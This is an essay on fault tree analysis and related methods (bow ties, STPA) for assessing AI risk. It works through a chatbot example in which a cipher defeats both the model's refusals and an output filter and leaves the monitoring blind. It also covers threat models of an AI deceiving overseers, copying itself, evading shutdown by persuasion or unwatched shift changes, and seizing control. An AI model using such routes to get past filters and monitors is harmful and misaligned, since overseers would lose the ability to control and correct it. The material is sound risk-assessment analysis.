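# Fault tree analysis in AI safety teaching and frontier AI risk assessment

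## How a fault tree works, and how it relates to Swiss cheese and bow tie models

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for working out how a particular accident could happen. An analyst picks an unwanted event, works backwards to its possible causes, and draws the result as a branching diagram. Each junction shows whether all the causes below it must occur or any one is enough. Engineers use fault trees for power plants, aircraft and data centres, but people who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether the method suits their subject. Dan Hendrycks teaches it in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, then calls it outdated. In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). They did not recommend fault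 tree analysis itself, but they did recommend two techniques that include a fault tree.

According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis around 1961 to evaluate the launch controls of the American Minuteman nuclear missile, and Boeing then applied it to the whole missile system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was teaching system safety analysis to its staff by 1975. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) turned the course material into the *Fault Tree Handbook* two years after the Three Mile Island accident.

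### Drawing the tree

The unwanted event at the head of the diagram is called the top event, and choosing it badly makes the rest of the tree unsound. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's update of the nuclear manual, that analysts get it wrong surprisingly often. The top event has to be something that either happens or doesn't, such as "a harmful answer reaches a user", once somebody has defined "harmful". "The chatbot is unsafe" is unsuitable because two people could look at the same chatbot and disagree. A tree also covers only its own top event, so the Minuteman analysts needed three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

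Next the analyst asks what would directly cause the top event, then what would directly cause each of those causes, and so on down. The steps should be small. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a tap that produces no water. The immediate causes are that the tap is faulty or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to the water company cutting off the supply may never write down the faulty tap.

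At each step, a gate joins the causes to their effect. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Most other gates are variations on these. A voting gate, for instance, might need any two of three inputs, and a "priority AND" gate needs its inputs to occur in a set order.

A branch stops at a basic event, a cause that the analyst does not break down further. Where to stop is a judgement call. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees go too deep than stop too early. They recommend stopping at the level where failure data exist, as long as the tree still shows which parts depend on each other. A single valve can have over a hundred parts, and failure rates do not exist for most of them.

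A fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst considered realistic, so it omits any cause that nobody thought of. It also cannot contain loops. *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) defines a fault tree as a directed graph without cycles, so one event may feed several gates, but no chain of causes may lead back to where it started. Real systems often have feedback. If a controller sends commands to an engine and the engine sends readings back, each can make the other fail. The analyst then has to cut the loop. When tracing why the controller failed, they count a bad reading only if it came from a fault inside the engine.

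### A worked example

A fault tree needs no numbers to be useful. But if the analyst has a probability for each basic event, and the events are independent (one occurring makes the others neither more nor less likely), two formulas carry the probabilities up the tree:

- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula uses complements because the event above an OR gate fails to occur in only one case, when none of the inputs occurs.

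Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind an output filter, a second program that checks each answer before the user sees it. The top event is that a harmful answer reaches a user. This happens if the model complies with a harmful request AND the filter misses the answer. The model complies if its training never taught it to refuse this kind of request OR if a manipulated prompt gets around the refusal. The numbers here are invented and apply to a single harmful request.

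```
Harmful answer reaches a user            AND
├── Model complies                       OR
│   ├── Training left a gap (T)          0.02
│   └── Manipulated prompt succeeds (M)  0.05
└── Output filter misses it (F)          0.1
```

The OR gate gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069. Multiplying by the filter's 0.1 gives 0.0069 for the top event, or about seven harmful answers per thousand harmful requests.

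The other thing to extract from the tree is its minimal cut sets. A cut set is any collection of basic events that together bring about the top event, and it is minimal if dropping any member would break it. In this tree, T, M and F together are a cut set, but not a minimal one, since T and F would have been enough. To find the minimal ones, the analyst writes the tree as a logical expression and multiplies out the brackets:

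(T or M) and F = (T and F) or (M and F)

So there are two minimal cut sets, {T, F} and {M, F}. Each contains two events, so no single failure lets a harmful answer through. This follows from the shape of the tree and would still hold if all three probabilities were badly wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues rate such qualitative information as highly as the numbers.

Cut sets also simplify the arithmetic. Their probabilities are 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which add up to 0.007. That is slightly more than the exact 0.0069, because the sum counts twice the rare case in which the training gap, the manipulated prompt and the filter's miss all occur. Engineers call this the rare event approximation, and they can hardly analyze large trees without it. Andrews and Lunt point out in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that for a tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets, the exact calculation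 needs about five billion terms just to correct for overlaps between pairs. The approximation works well when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1. With much larger probabilities it can be very inaccurate, and the sum can even exceed 1.

Finally, the analyst can set a basic event's probability to zero and see how far the top event's probability falls. If no manipulated prompt succeeded, it would drop from 0.0069 to 0.002. Closing the training gap would only bring it down to 0.005. A perfect filter would bring it to zero, since F belongs to both cut sets. Based on these numbers, the company should probably work on its filter.

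### What a common cause does to the numbers

That advice depends on the independence assumption. Without it, the probability of an AND gate with two inputs is P(A) × P(B given A), where the second factor is the chance of B once A has happened. If the filter missed exactly the answers that the model was willing to give, the second factor would be 1, and the top event would have a probability of 0.069, the same as with no filter.

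A less extreme case is a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several supposedly separate events happen together. Suppose some users write their requests in a cipher. The model can read the cipher and has never learned to refuse requests written in it, so it answers in the same cipher, which the filter cannot read. Call this event C and give it an (again invented) probability of 0.01. The analyst can add it through an OR gate just below the top event. Ruijters and Stoelinga show another way, which is to add C as an alternative cause of each failure that it affects, here "model complies" and "filter misses". After simplification both versions give the same expression:

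C or (T and F) or (M and F)

The top event now has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0069) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0168, nearly two and a half times what it was. The tree also has a new minimal cut set, {C}, which contains only one event because anybody who knows the cipher can get past both layers of protection.

The priorities shift as well:

| | Without the common cause | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
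| Top event as it stands | 0.0069 | 0.0168 |
| Filter misses half as often | 0.0035 | 0.0134 |
| No manipulated prompt succeeds | 0.0020 | 0.0120 |
| Filter never misses on its own | 0 | 0.0100 |

Halving the filter's ordinary misses now cuts the risk by only about a fifth, rather than by half as before, and no improvement to T, M or F can get the total below 0.01.

Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a system with three identical components, any one of which can keep it running. Each fails with probability 1 in 1,000, so if they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures instead have a cause that disables all three, such as a manufacturing defect, that probability rises to 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Adding a fourth identical component would barely help, because the same defect would disable it too.

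Common causes are hard to find. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that no algorithm can identify them from the tree alone, since they depend on facts that the tree leaves out. Experts can go through the minimal cut sets and look for events with a shared weakness, such as the failures of two valves from the same factory. A model and a filter that one company trained on overlapping data would be an obvious pair to check.

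### Swiss cheese, event trees and bow ties

The Swiss cheese model shows the same situation. Each defence is a slice of cheese, each weakness in it is a hole, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) describes how the psychologist James Reason developed the model over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), written for doctors, contrasts a "system approach" to mistakes with a "person approach", which attributes them to a forgetful or inattentive nurse or surgeon.

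In fault tree terms, Swiss cheese is an AND gate with one input per slice. The chatbot has two slices, the model's refusals and the output filter, and both have to fail. Culwick, Endlich and Prineas, writing about anaesthesia, also describe the fault tree as similar in concept to a Swiss cheese diagram. A fault tree also shows why each slice might have a hole. For the model's refusals, the reasons are the inputs to the OR gate under "model complies".

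Both models can also treat failures as independent when they are not. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. If "at random" means that each slice's holes open and close independently of those in the other slices, the chance of an accident is the product from the AND formula. A common cause, however, could open holes in several slices at once. Reason's theory allows for this, because it includes latent failures as well as the active failures of frontline workers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* gives poor management decisions and flawed technological design as examples of latent failures. A rushed launch date that cut short both the model's safety training and the filter's testing would be another. But the Swiss cheese picture has no obvious way to show that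 two holes have the same origin, whereas a fault tree can give that origin its own basic event.

Both diagrams stop at the accident. An event tree starts there, or at any other single event, and works forward through yes-or-no branches to the possible outcomes. Once a harmful answer has reached a user, the first branch might be whether the company's monitoring flags the conversation, and the next whether the user acts on the answer. These two branches make four paths. To get the probability of a path, the analyst multiplies the probability of the starting event by the probability of each branch, given everything that has happened before it. If monitoring misses 30% of these conversations, and users act on 20% of the answers that it misses (two more invented numbers), the worst path has a probability of 0.0168 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.001. Each branch's probability has to take earlier events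 into account because a cipher that defeated the filter may well defeat the monitoring too.

Large risk assessments combine event trees and fault trees. An event tree lays out the possible accident sequences, and wherever a branch depends on a complicated system failing, analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability of that failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a full assessment of the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

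A bow tie diagram puts both on one page, with the unwanted event as the knot in the middle. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, the left side is usually a fault tree of causes and the right side usually an event tree of consequences. Preventive barriers, like the filter, sit along the lines on the left, and protective barriers, like the monitoring, sit along the lines on the right. TUHH's *Bow-tie analysis* (2019) reports that the first bow ties seem to have appeared in 1979 in course material from the chemical company ICI, and that Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988.

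The UK Civil Aviation Authority, in *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology*, calls the bow tie a "simplified fusion" of the two trees and considers it strongest as a qualitative tool. One simplification is that the gates can be left out of the drawing. The left side typically shows a row of separate threats, each with its own line of barriers leading to the knot. The gate logic is still implied. Any one line is enough to cause the event (OR), and along each line the threat has to occur and every barrier has to fail (AND). But the chatbot's filter would appear twice, once on the line from the training gap and once on the line from the manipulated prompt, and the layout doesn't show that these are the same filter.

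## Why Hendrycks's textbook and Koessler and Schuett's review find fault trees too simple

Hendrycks's textbook introduces the Swiss cheese model, bow ties and fault trees together as "component failure" models of how accidents happen. After about five pages on the three, Hendrycks writes that safety engineers largely consider them too simple and out of date. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, also find fault trees too simple, but they disagree with Hendrycks about bow ties, even though a bow tie usually contains a fault tree.

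### What the textbook teaches

Hendrycks's textbook explains fault trees with two examples, a failed water pump and a fire. The pump's fault may be mechanical or electrical, and students can follow one branch down to a failed fuse, then to an overloaded circuit, and finally to a shorted wire or a power surge. Hendrycks points out that any one cause is enough to stop the pump, whereas a fire needs fuel, oxygen and enough heat together. This is the difference between an OR gate and an AND gate, although he uses neither term. He also leaves out cut sets and probabilities, and he draws no fault tree for an AI system. After reading this, a student could probably sketch a tree but wouldn't know how to use it to decide whether a company should work on its output filter or on its model's training.

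The other two models do get AI examples. For the bow tie, Hendrycks puts proxy gaming at the knot, which is when an AI does well on the objective its developers gave it, but in a way they didn't want. He lists preventive measures on the left, such as controlling any drive the AI has to seek power, and protective measures on the right, such as better tools for spotting unusual behaviour.

He describes a Swiss cheese model with three layers. Fine-tuning trains the model to reject harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" steers it away from actions that are bad for people, and "watchdogs" monitor it once it is in use. Each layer stops 90% of the risks that reach it, so out of 1,000 harmful attempts, 100 get past the first layer, 10 past the second and one past the third.

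This arithmetic assumes that each layer stops 90% of *whatever got past the earlier layers*. That is a demanding assumption, because those attempts have already beaten at least one defence and may well be the difficult ones. In an invented example, 50 of the 1,000 attempts use a trick that defeats all three layers, and each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the other layers. Tested by itself, each layer would stop 900 of the 1,000 attempts, or 90%, but the three layers together would let through about 50 attempts instead of one.

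Hendrycks partly guards against this. In a second Swiss cheese example, about AI systems that unexpectedly gain new abilities, he chooses layers that work in very different ways, such as increasing computing power in small steps, testing for hazardous abilities, and releasing a model to a few users first. Different kinds of defence are less likely to share a weakness. To measure how much less likely, a company would have to test the later layers on attempts that had already got past the earlier ones.

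Hendrycks then recommends decision trees as more flexible than fault trees and often more applicable to AI. His example comes from Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), which classifies large-scale harms through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a unified group is accountable for creating the AI. If not, the risk is diffusion of responsibility. If so, the remaining questions are whether the creators expected the AI to have a major impact, whether they expected it to pose a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers lead to six types of harm.

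Critch and Russell say their tree follows the same basic principle as a fault tree, so the two have more in common than the recommendation suggests. Their tree has the advantage of covering both possible answers to every question, so every harm belongs to some branch, whereas a fault tree leaves out whatever the analyst didn't think of. But Critch and Russell also warn that complete coverage can be useless. For example, asking whether the day of the month is a prime number would sort every possible harm into two groups but would explain nothing about them. Their tree also has no AND gates, so it cannot show which events would have to occur together, or which barrier would stop them. It is good for finding risks that a company has overlooked, but a fault tree is better for working out how a particular accident could happen.

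### Hendrycks's three objections

Hendrycks says that all three component failure models depend on chain-of-events reasoning. They represent an accident as a series of events, each directly causing the next, which an investigator traces back to a "root cause", usually a broken part or a human error. He thinks this reasoning fails in complex systems, where the parts interact to produce behaviour that none has alone, and in sociotechnical systems, where people and machines work together.

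Sometimes an accident happens even though every part works as intended. Hendrycks's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. He also notes that a normally diligent operator may become less careful if they believe a machine is doing part of the work. In the chatbot company, a reviewer might skim conversations because the filter has already checked them. A fault tree that gives the reviewer and the filter separate failure rates would miss this effect unless the analyst thought of it.

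**Nonlinear causality.** Causes can also form loops. Hendrycks describes a system that ranks adverts by relevance and learns from clicks. People click more on adverts at the top of the list. If the system underestimates this effect, an advert near the top collects clicks that look like evidence of relevance, so it stays there. If the system overestimates the effect, it may keep shuffling the adverts. Either way, there is no first event to trace the problem back to. This objection clearly applies to fault trees, because an analyst would have to cut the loop that causes the problem in order to draw one.

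Some conditions, called diffuse causes, make accidents more likely without directly causing any particular one. If people keep spilling drinks at a crowded venue, hiring a bigger room or inviting fewer people would probably work better than asking everyone who spilled one to be more careful. Hendrycks also counts safety culture and competitive pressure as diffuse causes. Even if a company prevents one specific accident, the same conditions may well produce another.

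He takes these objections from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who developed the main alternative to the older methods. Leveson and Thomas give a fuller version in *STPA Handbook* (2018). They argue that studying parts separately works only if each part behaves the same way alone as in the whole system, and only if feedback and other indirect interactions don't matter. In their view, a fault tree still describes chains of events even though it has many branches, because AND and OR logic just combines several chains in one diagram.

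They are right about the structure, since each path up a fault tree is still a series of direct causes. But the complaint about root causes seems weaker. With the cipher included, the chatbot's tree has three minimal cut sets, and the method doesn't require the analyst to treat any one of them as the root cause.

Hendrycks gives no source for the statement that safety engineers largely consider these models outdated. A slide by Leveson (2019) lists fault trees and bow ties among tools that are 40 to 65 years old, and contrasts their age with how much technology has changed since. But Leveson invented a rival method, and her opinion is weaker than evidence about the whole profession. On the textbook's website, a review question in *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods* lists three features of the models and asks students to explain why each one makes them unhelpful for complex systems,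 without inviting them to question whether it does.

### STPA

Leveson's alternative is STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, which treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, a program or an organisation) takes actions that affect some process, and gets feedback about the results.
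3. Go through the control actions and ask when each would be unsafe. It might be missing, harmful in that situation, badly timed, or too long or too short.
4. Work out why that could happen, including wrong feedback, bad design and failed parts.

Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company can take the model offline, and decides when by watching a count of the answers that the filter blocks. Then users discover the cipher. The filter can't read the answers, so it doesn't block them, the count stays low and the engineer leaves the model running. The unsafe control action is not taking the model offline while harmful answers are reaching users. One reason is missing feedback, since nobody counts the answers that the filter lets through. A fault tree could include this too, but an analyst using STPA has to ask about it. In the diagram that Thomas (2024) uses to teach the method, the controller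 acts on beliefs about the process that come from feedback, so a controller that isn't broken can still do something dangerous if its beliefs are wrong.

Both Hendrycks and Koessler and Schuett think STPA suits AI better than fault trees do. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published AI safety plan and found that it could identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. But fault trees are also structured, so this finding doesn't show that STPA is better than they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the theory behind STPA carries over to AI, where developers often specify behaviour through examples rather than written procedures. It also warns that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a detailed analysis of any kind.

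### How Koessler and Schuett chose their ten techniques

Koessler and Schuett wanted to give companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic practical advice on assessing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of widespread and severe harm. They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that lists popular risk assessment techniques, and looked for more in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. This turned up over 100. They then used four criteria to exclude techniques:

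- The technique covers only risks to the business, and not risks to society.
- It neglects rare events with extreme consequences.
- It aims to make people reliable at routine tasks.
- Engineers developed it to assess the reliability of hardware.

From the rest, they gave priority to techniques that can handle complex interactions, combine the views of different people, or give a clearer picture of the future. They added STPA for its handling of interactions, although the IEC standard doesn't list it. Their final selection has ten techniques, and fault tree analysis is not one of them:

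| Rating | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk typologies and taxonomies, Delphi technique (repeated rounds of expert forecasts), risk matrices |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis, fishbone method, causal mapping, bow tie analysis |
| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis (how forecast events affect each other), STPA, checklists |

Koessler and Schuett excluded fault trees mainly under their hardware criterion. They expect hardware failures to matter much less for catastrophic AI risks than they do in a power plant, though they would reconsider if that changed. They accept that most hardware techniques have other uses, but doubt that these techniques suit systems as complex as AI.

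Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had proposed using fault trees and event trees to study how a superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe. Koessler and Schuett object that such trees reduce causes to binary events and linear chains. "The model seeks power" is hard to treat as a yes-or-no event, because a model might do it slightly, or only in some situations. An analyst can choose a cut-off, but then a model just below it counts as perfectly safe. Koessler and Schuett's objection to linear chains resembles Hendrycks's complaint about chains of events, and they too suggest STPA as a possible replacement. Another possible replacement they suggest is causal mapping, in which a group draws arrows between events and looks for feedback loops.

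Their last reason is that fault trees overlap with other techniques. They say that a fishbone diagram already contains an implicit fault tree, and that the left side of a bow tie diagram is a fault tree.

The binary format can't have been decisive for Koessler and Schuett, because they also exclude the master logic diagram for "the same reasoning", and they describe it as similar to a fault tree but not limited to binary events. They are also much more cautious than Hendrycks, saying that fault trees on their own may be too simplistic and that variations of them may be very useful.

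In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object instead that classical risk assessment, including fault trees, assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That is difficult for a language model, which people use in many different situations, whose decisions are hard to inspect, and whose convincing output can hide its errors. They conclude that the classical approach is a poor fit without substantial adaptation. More flexible gates wouldn't solve this problem, and fishbone diagrams and bow ties have it too.

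### Why they kept fishbone diagrams and bow ties

A fishbone diagram has the problem at the head of the fish and categories of causes along its bones, such as people, equipment and management. The analyst fills in each category by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?". In an aviation example, the problem is a failed plane tyre. One cause under equipment is that the tyres were mismatched, because a newer version had replaced one of the old ones.

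For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest asking how a model could avoid being shut down during a test. The categories might be the model's dangerous abilities, the researchers and the testing process. Somebody might find, under the researchers, that the model could talk a person out of shutting it down and, under the testing process, that nobody is watching when researchers change shifts.

Koessler and Schuett describe the fishbone method as arguably a special type of fault tree analysis, but it has no gates. A fishbone diagram would show the persuasive model and the unwatched handover without showing whether either is enough by itself or both are needed, which an analyst needs to know to find the minimal cut sets. However, the categories help people consider causes outside their own speciality, and the exercise takes little time.

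Bow ties appeal to Koessler and Schuett mainly because the diagrams focus on barriers. More sophisticated versions also show what could weaken each barrier, and the training, audits and inspections that keep it working. One of their examples is a model that copies itself during or just after training. It might already have access to the training software or to extra hardware, or it might persuade somebody to provide access. Preventive barriers include keeping the computers off outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. Protective barriers, which apply once the model has copied itself, include automatic searches for copies and a response plan.

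They also put physical access controls on both sides of this bow tie. That makes sense, but a model that has got around these controls on the left may then face a barrier on the right that has already failed.

Koessler and Schuett recommend bow ties and fishbone diagrams rather than fault trees, but a company that follows their advice will still be using fault tree logic. They admit that both techniques assume linear chains and cannot handle complex interactions, such as competition between AI companies. They find much the same faults in fault trees. Their choice rested mostly on convenience and overlap. Where several techniques were very similar, they tried to choose one to represent the group, and they thought that fishbone diagrams and bow ties offered something extra.

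### Where a company should start

Koessler and Schuett see more use for a simple method than Hendrycks does. He groups the bow tie with outdated models and directs students towards approaches like STPA. They advise companies to start with a bow tie and then use STPA to expand on the complex issues.

Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" STPA, because it takes a lot of time to learn and apply and has no standard procedure. They report that experts still dispute whether it improves on established techniques, since it may find different causes rather than additional ones. Leveson and Thomas, however, say that STPA took much less time and money than the traditional methods in the comparisons they know of. Both could be right if STPA is quick and inexpensive for people who already know it, but most AI companies would have to learn it first.

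Some of the disagreement comes from the different audiences. Hendrycks is explaining to students how accidents happen, and a theory that ignores feedback and safety culture is a bad one, even if it is easy to draw. Koessler and Schuett are advising companies that may not have done any formal risk assessment and are more likely to use an easy method. They also tell companies never to rely on a single technique. But this doesn't fully explain why they recommend bow ties as a starting point and leave out fault trees, when bow ties have the same faults they object to in fault trees.

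Later researchers also disagree about bow ties. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes them among its techniques, with an example in which an AI pursues its own goals and the barriers include an internationally coordinated shutdown. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set aside fault trees, event trees and bow ties. They also object that these methods need an identifiable triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control of AI gradually. They cite Koessler and Schuett's review in support. The review does support them on linear chains, but it advises companies to use bow ties.

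## Why others build fault trees for AI, and what their trees show

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, built the fault trees that Koessler and Schuett objected to. They study the risk from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people in almost every area. They accept that this risk is new in some ways, above all because people could lose control to the AI. But they think it still arises from events and conditions involving people and the technologies they build, so methods that work for other technologies should work here too.

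### A small tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, draw a tree whose top event is a superintelligence causing a catastrophe such as human extinction:

```
Superintelligence causes a catastrophe         AND
├── Building one is possible
├── Somebody builds one                        OR
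│   ├── People build it directly
│   └── People build an AI that improves itself
├── It gains a decisive strategic advantage
└── Its actions are unsafe                     AND
    ├── Its goals are unsafe
    └── Nothing deters it
```

A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology or other resources big enough to take over the world. Goals are unsafe if pursuing them would cause a catastrophe, even by accident. For example, a machine whose only goal is to win at chess could cause one by continually taking humanity's resources to improve its chances.

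Multiplying out the brackets gives two minimal cut sets of five events each, which differ only in how people build the superintelligence. The other four events belong to both, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Stopping people from building a superintelligence directly would not be enough, because they could still build an AI that improves itself.

Nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible, which is one of the four shared events. The three that people might influence are the AI's strategic advantage, its goals and whatever might deter it. This is a useful result from such a small tree, but whether the AI's goals are unsafe is hardly an easier question than the one at the top of the tree.

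The tree also leaves out time. Barrett and Baum describe the risk as a race, in which people have to develop safety measures before they develop superintelligence. An AND gate can't show which comes first. They suggest event trees for this, including one with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough might happen.

### The larger model, and gates nobody can choose

A companion paper covers only the self-improvement route, but in more detail. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, list six conditions that all have to hold:

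1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People create an AI that does so.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People fail to make its goals safe.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it.

They then break some of these down and draw arrows from possible policies to the events each might affect. For example, a board that reviews risky research might easily notice a large project to imitate the human brain, but miss an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. Many branches also include an "other" event for causes nobody has thought of yet. This makes the tree more complete on paper, but an analyst would still have to guess the probability of an unknown cause.

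One gate in the model is labelled "AND/OR?". It joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI starts improving itself: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and anything else. If any one of these would be enough to make the AI safe, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, so the gate should be an AND. If the AI needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe, so the gate should be an OR. Barrett and Baum don't know which is right, so they suggest calculating both versions and giving each a probability.

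If each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others (an invented figure), the overall probability of failure is about 6% with an AND gate and about 94% with an OR gate. The chatbot's minimal cut sets would have been correct even if the probabilities were wrong, because the structure of its tree was known, but the structure of this tree is part of what researchers disagree about.

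Gates are also easy to get wrong by accident. Barrett and Baum describe two defences under containment: limits on the AI's self-improvement, and measures to contain it once it is superintelligent. They write that containment fails if either defence fails, then restate the condition as requiring both to fail. The restatement must be correct, because an AI that becomes superintelligent but stays contained has no decisive advantage.

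### Where the probabilities would come from

Neither paper estimates the risk. Nobody has data on superintelligence, so Barrett and Baum would ask experts, though they warn that experts have often been badly wrong about AI progress. They propose that AI specialists decide which events belong in the model, and that specialists in technology forecasting estimate quantities such as how long a major development usually takes. They also say the model should include intermediate steps, so that people can check some forecasts before they know whether the catastrophe will happen.

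Barrett and Baum also want probability distributions rather than single numbers. An expert can express a belief as a number of successes in a number of trials, so "10 in 100" gives the same rate as "1 in 10" but expresses more confidence. An analyst can then pool the answers, perhaps giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. But Barrett and Baum warn that if experts disagree because they start from different assumptions, an average may hide what a decision-maker most needs to know.

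In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) later took a published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and translated each man's arguments into probabilities for three of the six conditions. They set the other three probabilities to 1 for convenience.

| | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments |
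|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Baum and colleagues got about 0.25 when they weighted the arguments by how convincing they found them. They say that their inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and that the result is probably too high, partly because it is not certain that anyone will build a self-improving AI.

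These numbers should not be treated as forecasts, but they show where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree most. Their totals differ by a factor of about five, which is the product of three smaller factors: 1.2 for containment, 1.9 for whether an AI would correct its own goals, and 2.25 for whether people could give it safe ones. On these numbers, Bostrom and Goertzel should spend most of their time arguing about whether people could give an AI safe goals.

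Baum and colleagues also found a connection that the tree doesn't show. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes it easier to contain, but may make it harder for the AI to learn human values. A policy that lowers the first number in the table could therefore raise the second.

### What to estimate first

Chloé Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, make a more general case for fault trees in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They want analysts to develop scenarios and estimates together, because people need estimates to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it, and without a scenario analysts may estimate what is easy to measure rather than what matters. A fault tree helps because its minimal cut sets show analysts which combinations of events to quantify first.

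This is a good reason to draw the tree before collecting data, but the analyst can't set priorities from cut sets alone. A cut set with only one event may still matter less than a pair of common failures if that event has a probability of one in a million. The analyst needs at least rough probabilities to decide which ones are worth estimating more precisely.

Touzet and colleagues' own example also shows how much the result depends on drawing the tree properly. Their top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They list four possible branches in a sentence: AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them OR AI targets persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify the content. Without brackets, this sentence has several possible readings. The figures in the last column are for illustration only, calculated as if the four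 events were independent and each had a probability of 0.1.

| Reading | Minimal cut sets | Top event |
|---|---|---|
| (Fakes AND undetected) OR targeting OR amplification | One pair and two single events | 0.198 |
| Fakes AND (undetected OR targeting OR amplification) | Three pairs | 0.027 |
| Fakes AND undetected AND (targeting OR amplification) | Two sets of three | 0.002 |

The first reading follows the usual rule that AND comes before OR, but it makes little sense, because it implies that amplification would be enough to destabilise an election even with no fakes to amplify. The third is probably the intended reading. It makes the top event about a hundred times less likely than the first does, and an analyst using it would study different things.

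Even then, the tree would need more work. It leaves out whether anyone believes the fakes, and two people could disagree about whether an election had been "destabilised". The example is only a brief illustration in a table of methods, but drawing the tree would have required choosing the gates.

### A 12.8% chance of losing control?

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint posted in June 2026, uses numbers much more extensively. It puts them into a bow-tie diagram whose central event is people losing control, by 2070, of an advanced AI that can pursue its own strategy.

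There are six threats. Each has a base rate, which is the probability that the threat arises at all, and two or three barriers, each with a probability of failing when needed. These are the most likely values, with the product for each line:

| Threat | Base rate | Barriers and their failure rates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment 0.6, computing limits 0.4, alignment 0.45 | 0.016 |
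| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Testing and audits 0.5, international governance 0.55, computing limits 0.4 | 0.020 |
| Deception | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Locked-in values | 0.12 | Oversight and updates 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, kill switches 0.6, computing limits 0.4 | 0.022 |
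| Misuse by people | 0.10 | Access controls 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 0.025 |

"Alignment" here means techniques that keep an AI doing what people want as it becomes more capable. The products add up to about 12%. Misuse has the lowest base rate but the second-largest product, because it has only two barriers.

All these inputs are uncertain, so the model uses a range for each one, such as 0.5 to 0.7 for containment. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation 1,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results were between 11.3% and 14.4%.

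That interval is very narrow for a question about the year 2070, mainly because the model draws its inputs independently. In one run, deception might get a high base rate and power-seeking a low one, so the two partly cancel out. With this many inputs, most runs end up near the middle.

But the inputs aren't independent. Four barriers appear on more than one line, and alignment and computing limits appear on three each. If alignment techniques work badly against deception, they will probably work badly against self-improvement too. The base rates should also be correlated, because most of them depend on how soon somebody builds a sufficiently capable AI.

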